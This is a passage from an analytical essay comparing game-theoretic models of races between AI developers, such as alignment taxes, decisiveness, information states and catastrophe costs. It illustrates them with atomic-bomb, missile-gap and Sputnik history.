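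### How much danger is left

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk of disaster across all the capabilities the teams might have. Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1, µ = 2 and the original price of 1. If they know neither team's capability, each takes a safety level of 2/(1 × 2) = 1 and the risk is zero. If each knows only its own capability, its safety level is half that capability. The better of two teams has an average capability of 4/3, so the winner's average safety is 2/3 and the risk is 1/3. If they know both capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to 1. The average lead is also 2/3, but any lead beyond 1 adds no safety, so the average safety is only 7/12 and the risk is 5/12.

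Surprisingly, more knowledge makes this race more dangerous. With private knowledge, only teams of low capability take large risks, and such a team wins only if all its rivals are weak too. With public knowledge, the leader takes large risks whenever the second team is close, however capable both are. As µ, the importance of capability relative to precautions, grows, the risk falls in proportion to 1/µⁿ with private knowledge but only in proportion to 1/µ with public knowledge.

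The ranking doesn't always hold, even within the model. For two teams with e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk is 78% with private knowledge and 67% with public knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that luck can also reverse the ranking.

The paper's formulas give these risks for µ = 2:

| Teams | e | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
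| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column. When capabilities are public, this happens only because, as Bova and colleagues explain, the gap between the best two teams tends to be smaller when there are more teams. The average lead is µ/(n + 1), so it halves when the number of teams rises from two to five. For a given lead, the number of rivals makes no difference, so a leader three months ahead of its closest rival can bear the same tax whether it has one rival or nine.

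Adding teams can instead lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and µ is large. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because a weak and reckless team is unlikely to beat four others. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend merging teams in most situations. They think splitting teams would help only in very specific cases, and only if the new teams somehow forgot what they knew about each other.

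More teams also increase the danger in later models, but for a different reason. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, find that only the most competitive teams take part if research is costly and the winner takes all. So n in the first model is better read as the number of serious contenders than as the number of companies working on AI.

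Lowering e helps more reliably. When capabilities are public, halving e doubles the tax that a given lead can support. Bova and colleagues' windfall clause shows how large the benefit might be. With two firms, µ = 2 and e = 0.5, the risk is 23% and each firm can expect a payoff of about 0.58. Suppose both firms pledge the whole prize to outside causes, an outcome they regard as 40% as bad as a disaster. Neither then cares who wins, so both choose full safety and each gets 0.6 for certain, slightly more than before. This depends on each firm believing that a winner with enormous new power would keep its promise.

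### The assumptions behind the rule

The most questionable assumption is also one of the least conspicuous. In the paper, a team that takes no precautions causes a disaster for certain. Few people who run AI companies believe this about their own work. If the probability is only p, the tolerable tax when capabilities are public becomes

Δ or pΔ/e, whichever is larger.

To see why, suppose the leader does all the safety work even though the tax, t, is larger than its lead, Δ. The laggard can overtake it by skipping a share Δ/t of the safety work. If skipping all of it carries a risk p of disaster, skipping this share carries a risk of pΔ/t, which deters the laggard only if it is at least e, the cost of losing. With the 15% risk that Roussel and colleagues use for p, the tolerable tax is larger than the lead only if e is below 0.15, meaning that the rivals hardly mind losing. In any fiercer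 race, the tolerable tax equals the lead. The six-month tax was tolerable with a three-month lead because the laggard expected certain disaster if it took no precautions.

The finding about knowledge depends on the same assumption. Take the two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2 again, but let a winner without precautions cause a disaster 15% of the time. If the teams know nothing, they now take no precautions at all. A team that took full precautions alone would remove a 15% risk, but its chance of winning would fall from 50% to 12.5%. The overall risk is therefore 15%. If the teams know both capabilities, the leader can still spend its lead on safety without losing, and the risk is 5/12 of 15%, or about 6%. Secrecy protects these teams only if they are afraid of their own technology. (A catastrophe far worse than losing would make them more afraid, and the paper doesn't allow for one.)

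Armstrong and colleagues also have each team choose its safety level once, before a race that ends with the first AI. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a paper on sharing technology in return for restraint, contrasts its model with static ones like Armstrong's, which have a finite and known endpoint. Real developers can take more care when they see a danger, or less when a rival catches up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, which allows cooperation that a single choice rules out.

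Adding even a second period changes the results. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can each deploy an AI now or later, and can withdraw it if it proves unsafe. The first to deploy gains market share, but a firm that waits can learn from its rival's experience. At moderate risk, competition makes the firms deploy too early. At higher risk, they may deploy later than would be best for their joint profits, because each would rather wait and learn from the other's deployment. At very high risk, neither deploys early, with or without competition. The model fits a chatbot better than a superintelligence, because nobody can withdraw a system that has escaped control.

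In the 2013 model, only the winner's precautions affect safety. Roussel and colleagues make the same assumption but concede that a losing state might still build its own superintelligence. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead treat overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's precautions. Developers then take fewer precautions, because each gets less of the benefit from the precautions it takes. For two teams that know nothing, with e = 1, µ = 2 and equal weights, the safety level falls from 1 to 0.5 and the risk rises from zero to 50%.

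In a comment under *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, its author reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. If a loser's misaligned AI can also cause a catastrophe, then at high enough risk each side does best to hold back, regardless of what the other does. The results differ because the available choices differ. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, developers always build something, and a rival's carelessness reduces the benefit of their care. In the comment, a side can decline to build, which completely removes one source of danger.

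*Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a longer lead can increase risk, although the rule implies that it never does. The paper models states that may deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. A laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. But when enmity is high, a larger gap means more risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the work. A laggard with no hope of winning safely has little reason to wait. This matters most for a winner-take-all race, where enmity is high by definition.

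In remarks quoted in *Superintelligence 28*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage doubted that the model was realistic enough to use as it stands, because safety and capability might not trade off at all if customers reward careful companies or if useful AI has to work closely with people. A commenter replied that these cases need the least attention because the incentives are already good. That seems right for the question of which taxes survive. A safety measure that doesn't put a developer at a net disadvantage survives any race, so the rule is needed only for measures that do.

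For those, the limit is so exact mainly because the model assumes that the highest score always wins. A leader can therefore use almost its whole lead for safety and still be sure of winning, and a laggard knows exactly how much safety it must give up to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a "strong assumption" because it requires perfect knowledge of how research effort turns into results.

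## When luck matters and rivals' progress is secret

Emery-Xu and colleagues replace that assumption with their logistic contest, in which better performance improves a developer's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee a win. The decisiveness parameter, m, sets how much a performance gap shifts the odds. The two developers' choices and payoffs stay as in the 2013 model. When the developers perform equally well, a small gain in performance raises the chance of winning by m/4 times the gain, whereas in the 2013 model any gain made the win certain. Roussel and colleagues use the same kind of contest in their model of a moratorium, with a parameter for technological uncertainty.

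### Two equal developers with everything at stake

When capabilities are known, Emery-Xu and colleagues mostly have to solve their model by computer, but it can be solved by hand if the two developers are exactly equal. That derivation extends their model and is not one of their findings.

Let full safety cost t, and suppose both developers have chosen the same safety level s. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its performance rises by tε and its chance of winning by mtε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth es, so the cut gains it esmtε/4. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now has an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost are equal at

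s = 2/(met).

Full safety therefore survives without any lead if t ≤ 2/(me).

When e = 1, the loser gets nothing, and two equal developers both accept any tax up to 1 if m = 2, but only up to 1/3 if m = 6. In the second case, if full safety requires a tax of 1, each developer adopts a third of it. At either limit, a developer that accepted the limiting tax while its rival accepted none would still win 12% of the time.

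Winner-take-all can mean that the winner gets the whole prize or that the slightest edge wins. Between equals, only the second drives the tax to zero. The stakes also matter, since halving e doubles the limit, but the limit stays above zero for any finite m.

### The same result in months

To put this in months, suppose, as a guess, that a developer three months ahead would beat its rival 90% of the time if neither incurred any tax. Then m is about 0.73 per month. The table gives the largest tax at which the developer in question still chooses full safety, with e = 1. The lower two rows use the 15% risk from Roussel and colleagues instead of assuming certain disaster.

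| Position and risk without precautions | Best performer always wins | A three-month lead wins 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Level, disaster certain | 0 | 2.7 months |
| Three months ahead, disaster certain | 3 months | 4.1 months |
| Level, 15% risk | 0 | 12 days |
| Three months ahead, 15% risk | 3 months | 1 month |

If developers expect disaster without precautions, luck raises the tolerable tax in both positions. The lead also matters less, since a three-month lead adds only 1.4 months to the tolerable tax.

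If developers see only a 15% risk, luck helps equally matched developers a little and hurts a leader a lot. With luck involved, each month the leader spends on safety lowers its chance of winning, even if it stays ahead. If the laggard does no safety work, a one-month tax cuts the leader's chance from 90% to about 81%. That loss is about as large as the benefit of removing a 15% risk. If full safety takes more than about 2.4 months, this leader does no safety work. In the 2013 model, it would have spent its three months on safety regardless.

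For equal developers, the 12-day limit corresponds to a compute overhead of about 8% at tenfold yearly growth. Above about 15 days, they too take no precautions. So equal developers accept only a small alignment tax, unless they are very afraid of their own technology.

All of this depends on m, which Emery-Xu and colleagues admit is hard to quantify. They suggest judging it by how confident developers sound about what it will take to succeed. In their EA Forum summary of the paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager use luck to explain why leading AI laboratories published their results and still invested in safety, contrary to the 2013 model. Another possible reason is that customers wanted much of that safety work, so it didn't put the laboratories at a net disadvantage.

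### What each side knows about the other

Armstrong and colleagues compared three states of knowledge and found that public knowledge can be the most dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the same three states and find that this is true only when decisiveness is high.

**Nobody knows any capability.** Each developer has an even chance of being behind and can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. The formula in the paper is

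s = µ / (2e[F(µ) − F(0)]),

where µ is the maximum capability and F is the distribution of a rival's capability with luck added. The bracket equals 1 when luck plays no part, which gives back the 2013 result for two teams, and it shrinks as luck grows. With µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, the values in the paper's main example, the risk of disaster is 20% at unlimited decisiveness but only about 5% at m = 6.

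**Each developer knows only its own capability.** As in the 2013 model, weak developers cut corners on safety, and the danger is that one of them wins, which luck makes possible even against a strong rival.

**When everyone knows both capabilities**, the risk depends strongly on the gap between them, and a smaller gap makes the race more dangerous. In the model with m = 6 and e = 0.9, two developers who learn that they are level each choose a safety level of 0.37, so the risk is 63%. The risk falls to about 25% if they learn that they are 0.8 apart, and to 4% if they are 1.2 apart.

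Whether public knowledge is better on average depends on which effect is larger. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' example, the two are equal at about m = 6, with public knowledge safer below that value and private knowledge safer above it. This is because luck affects the result most in close races. When two developers know they are level, a little more performance changes their chances more than it would at any other point, so a fall in m quickly weakens the reason to cut corners. A developer that doesn't know where its rival stands is usually not in a close race, so a little extra performance seldom changes the result, whatever m is.

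Public knowledge also does less harm than the crossing suggests. For these values of µ and e, the 2013 formulas put the risk at 49.5% whether knowledge is private or public. The two risks therefore diverge at m = 6 and become equal again when there is no luck.

A closer race isn't always riskier either. At m = 2 and e = 1, with an alignment tax of 1 for full safety, two level developers both choose full safety. If one is half a unit behind, it lowers its safety to 0.78, and the overall risk rises from zero to about 8%. *Safety Not Guaranteed* illustrates the same danger with runners near the end of a race. Those far behind give up and those neck and neck can win honestly, so those slightly behind are the most tempted to cut a corner.

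In the paper, ignorance is always at least as safe as private knowledge. But as in the 2013 model, ignorance stops protecting developers who think taking no precautions carries only a 15% risk. With m = 6 and the other values from the main example, two such developers take no precautions if they are ignorant, while a leader that knows it is more than about 0.6 ahead still takes some.

### When the loser's carelessness also counts

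In the version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model that also counts the loser's precautions, the winner's safety has a weight γ, between 0.5 and 1, and the loser's a weight 1 − γ. Applied to the two equal developers above, this changes their safety level to

s = 2[γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e)] / (met).

At e = 1 the bracket equals γ. If both developers' safety counts equally, the tolerable tax is halved, so the 2.7 months in the table become about 1.4 months and the 12 days become 6.

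A second effect works in the opposite direction. When e is below 1, weak developers become more careful because their choices matter even if they lose. The moderately strong developers then take the most risk, and they are also more likely to win. In the paper's simulations, the risk rises in all three states of knowledge as the loser's weight grows. It rises fastest when decisiveness is also high, and can then approach its maximum while e is still low.

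Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, goes further and assumes that the least careful developer alone determines the risk. Once a rival has been reckless, extra care lowers a developer's chance of winning without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium everyone matches the most reckless player. The model also uses a different contest, in which each player's chance of winning is proportional to its strength raised to a power α. The result about decisiveness is the same. However little the players value the prize, they all drop every restriction once α exceeds some threshold. Agreement between two different contest models is stronger evidence for the role of decisiveness than either model alone.

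### The German bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with Cold War and wartime races. The best documented is the American race to build an atomic bomb, which began out of fear that Germany would build one.

Fear of a German bomb was at its height in mid-1942. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, quotes a memo from that June by Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the American project's Chicago laboratory. Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. He had no intelligence to go on and assumed that German scientists were as capable as American ones. The warning also strengthened the case for speeding up his own programme. At about that time, Germany was deciding against a bomb because it judged the effort too large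 to finish during the war.

The Allies learned this slowly:

- By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was going nowhere.
- In January 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied that while doubts remained "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion".
- In February 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told members of Congress that the country was probably in a race. By June, Stimson was describing the race in the past tense.
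- In November 1944, Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of a mission that followed the troops to inspect German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't soon get one. Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the following spring.

The logistic model shows how much this kind of doubt raises the tolerable tax. Suppose two equal developers each see only a probability r that they have a rival at all. By the same reasoning as before, the tolerable tax is (2 − r)/r times as large as when both are certain of a rival, which is 3 times as large at r = 50% and 19 times at r = 10%. If the project had behaved like the developers in the model, it should have become much more willing to slow down for safety during 1944, but Groves treated a doubtful rival much like a certain one.

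Work on the bomb continued at full speed for reasons that the model leaves out. The target had shifted towards Japan, and Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that the timetable required a bomb before the war ended. This deadline gave the project a reason to keep its pace even without a German rival. Wellerstein reports that only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos once it was clear that Germany was not in the race.

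It is harder to show that the error about Germany lowered the safety tax. The main evidence concerns Edward Teller's suggestion, in the summer of 1942, that a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that the United States pressed on to the first test in 1945 despite Teller's fears, and treat this as a sign that safety had lost priority as the bomb came within reach. In Ord's account, the physicists did the calculations at once, and the results convinced Teller and the others that a runaway explosion was impossible. The project skipped outside review, which Ord attributes to wartime secrecy. Having a second team check the calculations would have taken little time. Secrecy made the project less careful because it kept out critics, not because it made anyone hurry.

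The check may have been less reliable than it looked. In 1954, with much more experience, American scientists still got the yield of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb wrong by a factor of three.

Another episode fits the model better. By mid-1943, some of the project's leading scientists feared that Germany had been running reactors for years and might poison Allied food with radioactive material. They began theoretical work on such a weapon, and stopped after deciding that Germany was unlikely to use one. Ord takes this as a case where ignorance of a rival sped up dangerous work. But he also thinks Germany would very likely have expanded its own programme if it had been well informed about the American one in 1942.

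The claim about decisiveness also holds only in part. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from 44 tons to about a pound. As the uncertainty shrank, the United States committed to building one, and spending rose from $15 million in the three years before September 1942 to about $1.8 billion in the next three. This is good evidence that clearer prospects bring more effort, although the country was also at war by then. It provides little evidence about safety.

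### The missile gap and Sputnik

In the late 1950s, American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay that draws on the memoir of the nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, reports that the Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961, perhaps by 1959, and thousands later in the decade. In June 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number at four, while the United States had about forty.

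The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, hoping the Americans would accept that they were behind and give way. Instead, the Americans concluded that they were weak and built missiles quickly. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a race with private knowledge and a large gap. According to the paper, the race might not have happened if the Soviet Union had been able to back up its claims.

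This reading is doubtful. In the model, a laggard that knows it is far behind competes less, but American officials believed they were far behind and competed more. Proof of a Soviet lead would have strengthened the belief that drove the build-up. Proof that the Soviet Union had only four missiles might have calmed them, but even that is uncertain, because Washington knew the true number in 1961 and the American force still grew from 40 missiles that year to over 1,000 by 1965, according to the paper's own figures.

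The missile gap is also a poor test of the alignment tax. The paper excludes arms races to build more of an existing weapon, because nobody wins them by being first. Some nuclear precautions do carry a tax because they reduce readiness. *Safety Not Guaranteed* mentions two: keeping forces off high alert and fitting locks that need a code. These accounts show that the United States spent more money sooner, but none shows that the supposed gap made it give up such precautions.

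Sputnik is the paper's example of a close race with public knowledge. According to the paper, President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority and underestimated Soviet progress. He made the programme a priority after Sputnik's launch in October 1957, which everyone could see. An American attempt failed in December, and the first American satellite went up in January 1958, four months after Sputnik.

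News of a close rival clearly sped up the work. The failed launch might be a sign of haste, but Emery-Xu and colleagues say the programme was already suffering delays, and they don't identify a precaution that anyone dropped. The case is also hard to separate from the missile gap, which involved the same two states and was announced in an official report five weeks after Sputnik. Classifying Sputnik as "public and close" and the missile gap as "private and far" requires assuming what American officials learned from the same news.

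A stronger example of a harmful mistake about a rival may be the Soviet biological weapons programme of the 1970s. According to *Are you really in a race?*, the Soviet Union cheated on the treaty banning such weapons because it assumed the United States would cheat, although the United States had already closed its programme. *Safety Not Guaranteed* records that pathogens escaped from Soviet laboratories several times. The mistake helps explain why the laboratories existed, but it is a weaker explanation for the leaks.

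These cases were chosen because someone wrongly believed they were behind. The essay itself lists an opposite error, when American officials expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb and it took four years. Together, the cases support the view that beliefs about rivals change how fast states go. The further claim that states going faster also put less into safety rests mostly on the models.

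### What a developer gives away by speaking

In both models, what each developer knows is fixed in advance, but in practice developers can choose what to reveal, and secrets leak. In 1940 Soviet scientists inferred that the United States was working on a bomb because the names of leading physicists had vanished from the journals. Ord estimates that even with security like that of Los Alamos, a laboratory's key ideas would reach its rivals in two months to two years. A leader that plans to build first and do its safety work at the end may by then have lost the lead it needed for that work. AI laboratories can still hide their best systems for a time, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a delay before rivals see a model that a firm uses internally.

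Kocourek's *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* finds that a firm in an ordinary patent race gains from announcing a breakthrough only if research is costly and its rival hasn't already announced one. If the technology is dangerous, a firm may also want to announce a breakthrough to warn people. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has verified a hazard and can publish the evidence. Publishing lets defenders reduce the danger, but a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up.

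Suppose that 60% of laboratories with such evidence are advanced, and that the rival speeds up only if it thinks the sender is at least 50% likely to be advanced. Suppose also that a laboratory gains 1 from publishing, before the cost of preparing the report, and that if the rival speeds up, it loses 2 if it is advanced and 1 if it isn't. Under Ding's formulas, the rival then speeds up after a quarter of warnings. Advanced laboratories have more to lose, so they publish only two thirds as often as the others, which lowers the rival's estimate that a sender is advanced to exactly 50%.

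If a subsidy doubles the value of publishing, warnings become twice as common and the rival speeds up after half of them instead of a quarter, so it speeds up four times as often. Yet the share of warnings from advanced laboratories stays at 50%, and an official who looked only at the published reports would see no sign of a fiercer race.

Ding shows that a laboratory's voluntary warnings still always reduce the risk of an accident on balance if the accident would hurt the laboratory too and lowering that risk is its only reward for publishing. If a warning wouldn't lower the risk, the laboratory would stay silent. A large enough subsidy can remove this guarantee. The result also assumes that the rival still has a chance to catch up. If the lead were insurmountable, the same news would discourage the rival, much as in the public case of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

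Ding opens with a real warning from April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding notes that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. There is better evidence of such an effect in mathematics, where OpenAI reported that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

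Requiring laboratories to publish their capabilities could make a close race safer or more dangerous, depending on whether m is above or below the crossing at 6. Nobody can measure m in a real race, so a regulator would have to guess it. Bobtcheff (2025), writing about rules that would make scientists disclose negative results, recommends dealing with winner-takes-all competition first and regulating transparency only once competition is mild enough. The same order makes sense here, because lowering e does not reduce safety in any of the three states of knowledge.

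## Whether a worse catastrophe makes developers pay more

Because e is the harm from losing divided by the harm from a catastrophe, it should fall when the catastrophe becomes worse, as it does when losing becomes less bad. A developer that comes to believe AI could kill everyone should then accept a larger alignment tax. Roussel and colleagues find that states become willing to pause once they fear a catastrophe enough, but Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that no catastrophe is bad enough to slow a race. Both assume that a catastrophe would hit every player, whoever caused it.

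### How fear can make a pause pay

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a safe win is worth 1 to a state, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C. W is the winner's advantage, and at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. C has no upper limit, so a catastrophe can be far worse than getting nothing. In these units, e = W/(1 + C). With W held at 1, e falls from 1 at C = 0 to 0.1 at C = 9.

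Each state either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which makes its AI safe but lowers its chance of winning. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's performance, and a parameter σ sets how much luck matters. σ is the inverse of the decisiveness m, so σ = 0.1 means m = 10. At that value, a state that pauses while an equal rival races still wins 18% of the time.

Suppose two states are evenly matched and the prize for winning, W, is 1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win. If one breaks the pause, its chance of a safe win rises to 69.5%, but it creates a 12.3% chance of catastrophe. Breaking the pause adds 0.195 to its expected prize and 0.123C to its expected loss from catastrophe, so it keeps the pause if C is above 0.195/0.123, or about 1.6.

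Now suppose the rival is already racing. A state that pauses anyway cuts its chance of a safe win from 42.5% to 18.2%. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 15% to 12.3%, because the rival will probably win and its AI is as risky as before. Pausing now lowers the chance of a safe win by 24.3 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 2.7, so the state pauses only if C is above about 8.9.

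The general formulas apply to either state. Let P be its chance of winning when both make the same choice, s the safety level of a state that races (0.85 here), and B = (1 − s)/σ. It pauses beside a pausing rival if

C ≥ W(1 − P)(1 − e^(−B))/(1 − s) − 1,

and against a racing rival if

C ≥ sW(1 − P)(e^B − 1)/(1 − s) − 1.

(The e in these two formulas is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.) If one state is 0.2 ahead, its P is 88% and the laggard's is 12%. The leader then pauses at any C if the laggard also pauses, and at a C above about 1.4 if the laggard races. The laggard pauses only if C is at least 3.6 when the leader pauses, or at least 16.4 when the leader races.

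Roussel and colleagues sort the outcomes into four "worlds". With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas put them at these values of C:

| World | What is stable | Level states | Leader 0.2 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both race, or both pause | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Subversion | Leader pauses, laggard races | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

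In the Subversion world, the leader fears a catastrophe enough to pause alone. Its lead is larger than the tax, so it still wins 62% of the time. The laggard races because it would otherwise almost certainly lose.

A lead of 0.2 raises the minimum C at which a mutual pause can hold from 1.6 to 3.6, but it also removes the need for trust. When the states are level, each needs to trust the other until C reaches 8.9. With the lead, neither does, because the leader will pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard knows this.

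More luck (a higher σ) and a smaller prize (a lower W) both lower the two thresholds. For level states, doubling σ to 0.2 reduces them from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. Cutting W to 0.7 instead reduces them to about 0.8 and 5.9.

The model uses the same number, 0.15, for both the risk of racing and the speed gained by it, which makes some results look odd. Raising it to 0.30 makes racing twice as dangerous, yet the C needed for a state to pause against a racing rival rises from 8.9 to 21, because racing also brings a bigger advantage. Finding the tolerable tax requires separating the risk from the speed gain.

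The 15% is also a judgment. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The survey questions did not cover the risk added by choosing to race.

### Why the catastrophe can drop out

Tan models two states that choose when to deploy AGI. They pay the alignment tax in time, because the chance that the AI is aligned, π, rises with the time they spend on safety research. Deployment costs I. An aligned AGI is worth V in total, of which the follower gets a share S. A misaligned one costs each side D. The payoffs are

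leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The term (1 − π)D is the same in both lines. A state prefers leading to following when the first payoff is larger than the second, so the term cancels and leaves

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π).

The preemption threshold on the right-hand side does not depend on D. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Once V exceeds the threshold, each state wants to deploy first, whether a misaligned AGI would cause a recession or human extinction.

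Deploying can still be a bad bet. The leader's payoff is positive only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), and this survival threshold does rise with D. Between the two thresholds lies what Tan calls the suicide region, where a state expects to lose by deploying but expects to lose more if its rival deploys first. Someone deciding for both states together would wait longer still, because a catastrophe costs them 2D. With I = 1, an 85% chance of alignment and nothing for the follower, the thresholds are as follows:

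| D | A state deploys to preempt its rival | Deploying is worth it for the leader | Deploying is worth it for both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 1.2 | 10.0 | 18.8 |

With S = 0, any positive D creates a suicide region, and it grows with D. (The condition printed in the paper's second proposition is wrong. It should be D > IS/((1 − 2S)(1 − π)), which doesn't affect the argument.)

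Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. The threshold for a first strike is (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is now the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, so a more destructive war does deter. But this formula is identical to the survival threshold with S = 0. The results differ because of what Tan assumes about the rival, not because of how destructive the technology is. A nuclear power that waits gets a payoff of zero, because Tan assumes its enemy won't strike either, while a state that waits to deploy AGI always sees its rival deploy.

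### The saviour premium

The cancellation is exact only if both states' systems are equally risky. A developer that thinks its own AI is safer has another reason to hurry. If it gives itself a chance π₁ of alignment and its rival a lower chance π₂, then with S = 0 the advantage of leading over following is

π₁V − I + D(π₁ − π₂).

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. Here a worse catastrophe makes the developer go faster. With I = 1, D = 5 and chances of 85% and 75%, the premium is 0.5, and the preemption threshold falls from about 1.2 to 0.6. At D = 10 the threshold reaches zero, so this developer would deploy an AGI with no commercial value just to keep its rival from deploying first.

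Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI. They can't all be right that their rivals are more dangerous, but the premium depends only on what each believes. If every developer believes its rivals are more dangerous, they all speed up.

The belief excuses cutting corners only up to a point, though, because a developer that drops its precautions loses the safety advantage that justified its hurry. The saviour premium therefore gives it a reason to deploy before its rival and to stay safer than that rival.

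### Whether restraint changes the danger or only who causes it

The two papers disagree about how much a developer lowers the risk of catastrophe by holding back. In every version of the problem, a developer should hold back if C times the reduction in risk is worth more than the prize it gives up. Roussel and colleagues' level states lower the risk by 12.3 points if they hold back and their rival also pauses, so a moderate C is enough. If the rival keeps racing, they lower it by only 2.7 points, and C has to be several times larger. Tan's states don't lower the risk at all, because the rival deploys an equally dangerous system instead, so no D is large enough to justify holding back. A self-declared saviour believes that holding back would raise the risk.

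Roussel and colleagues' formulas reproduce the cancellation if luck is removed. As σ shrinks, a state that pauses while an equal rival races becomes certain to lose, and the C it needs grows without limit, already reaching 53 at σ = 0.05. The C that evenly matched states need to maintain a mutual pause rises only to 2.3.

If this diagnosis is right, a model in which the rival can do either should produce both results. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), provides such a model. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A and the second gets B. If only one accelerates, the other has a chance x, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c.

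A country that breaks mutual restraint gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) but causes c, so mutual restraint is stable if c exceeds the gain. If its rival accelerates, the country bears c whatever it does, so accelerating is always better and mutual acceleration is stable for every value of c. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when c is smaller than the gain. When c is larger, it is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

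Tan discusses this report and explains the difference in much the same way. He writes that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while he describes a race already under way, where the opponent's acceleration is the default. Restraint could still be useful in a race under way if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. A country could then lower the risk by holding back alone, and it would do so if the difference were large enough. The RAND report assumes that one accelerating country is as dangerous as two, and lists this among its limitations.

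*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, from August 2026, passes the same test. Winning is worth W in that post, losing costs the same amount, and doom is worth D, a large negative number. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. A side that builds alone gets (1 − p)W + pD, where p is the probability of doom, and this is negative if

p > W / (W + |D|).

Above that value the game is a stag hunt, another name for the trust dilemma, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. If doom is as bad as winning is good, p has to be above 50%. If doom is nine times as bad, p has to be above only 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, only 1%. But when the other side builds, building is better than refraining by (1 − p)W, which again doesn't depend on D.

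The post responds to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that a treaty couldn't work unless the probability of doom was "well north of 50%", because a side that built in secret and succeeded would win outright. Ash is right that fear of doom doesn't help against a rival that is certain to cheat, but the post is also right that a treaty can work at much lower probabilities if each side expects the other to comply. The disagreement is really about whether each side can verify the other's compliance, which an estimate of the probability of doom can't settle.

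### How much trust a pause needs

Most developers are unsure what a rival will do. For the three models where the rival can hold back, the table shows how likely the rival must be to do so before restraint becomes the better choice. All three calculations assume equal players and a 15% risk. In the first two models, a safe win is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. The calculation for the RAND model sets x at 18%, to match Roussel and colleagues, and treats c as a 15% chance of losing C.

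| Cost of catastrophe, C | Roussel and colleagues | Abraham and colleagues | *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | Restraint never pays | Restraint never pays |
| 3 | 48% | 71% | Restraint never pays |
| 5 | 20% | 42% | Restraint never pays |
| 10 | None needed | 21% | 57% |
| 100 | None needed | 2% | 6% |

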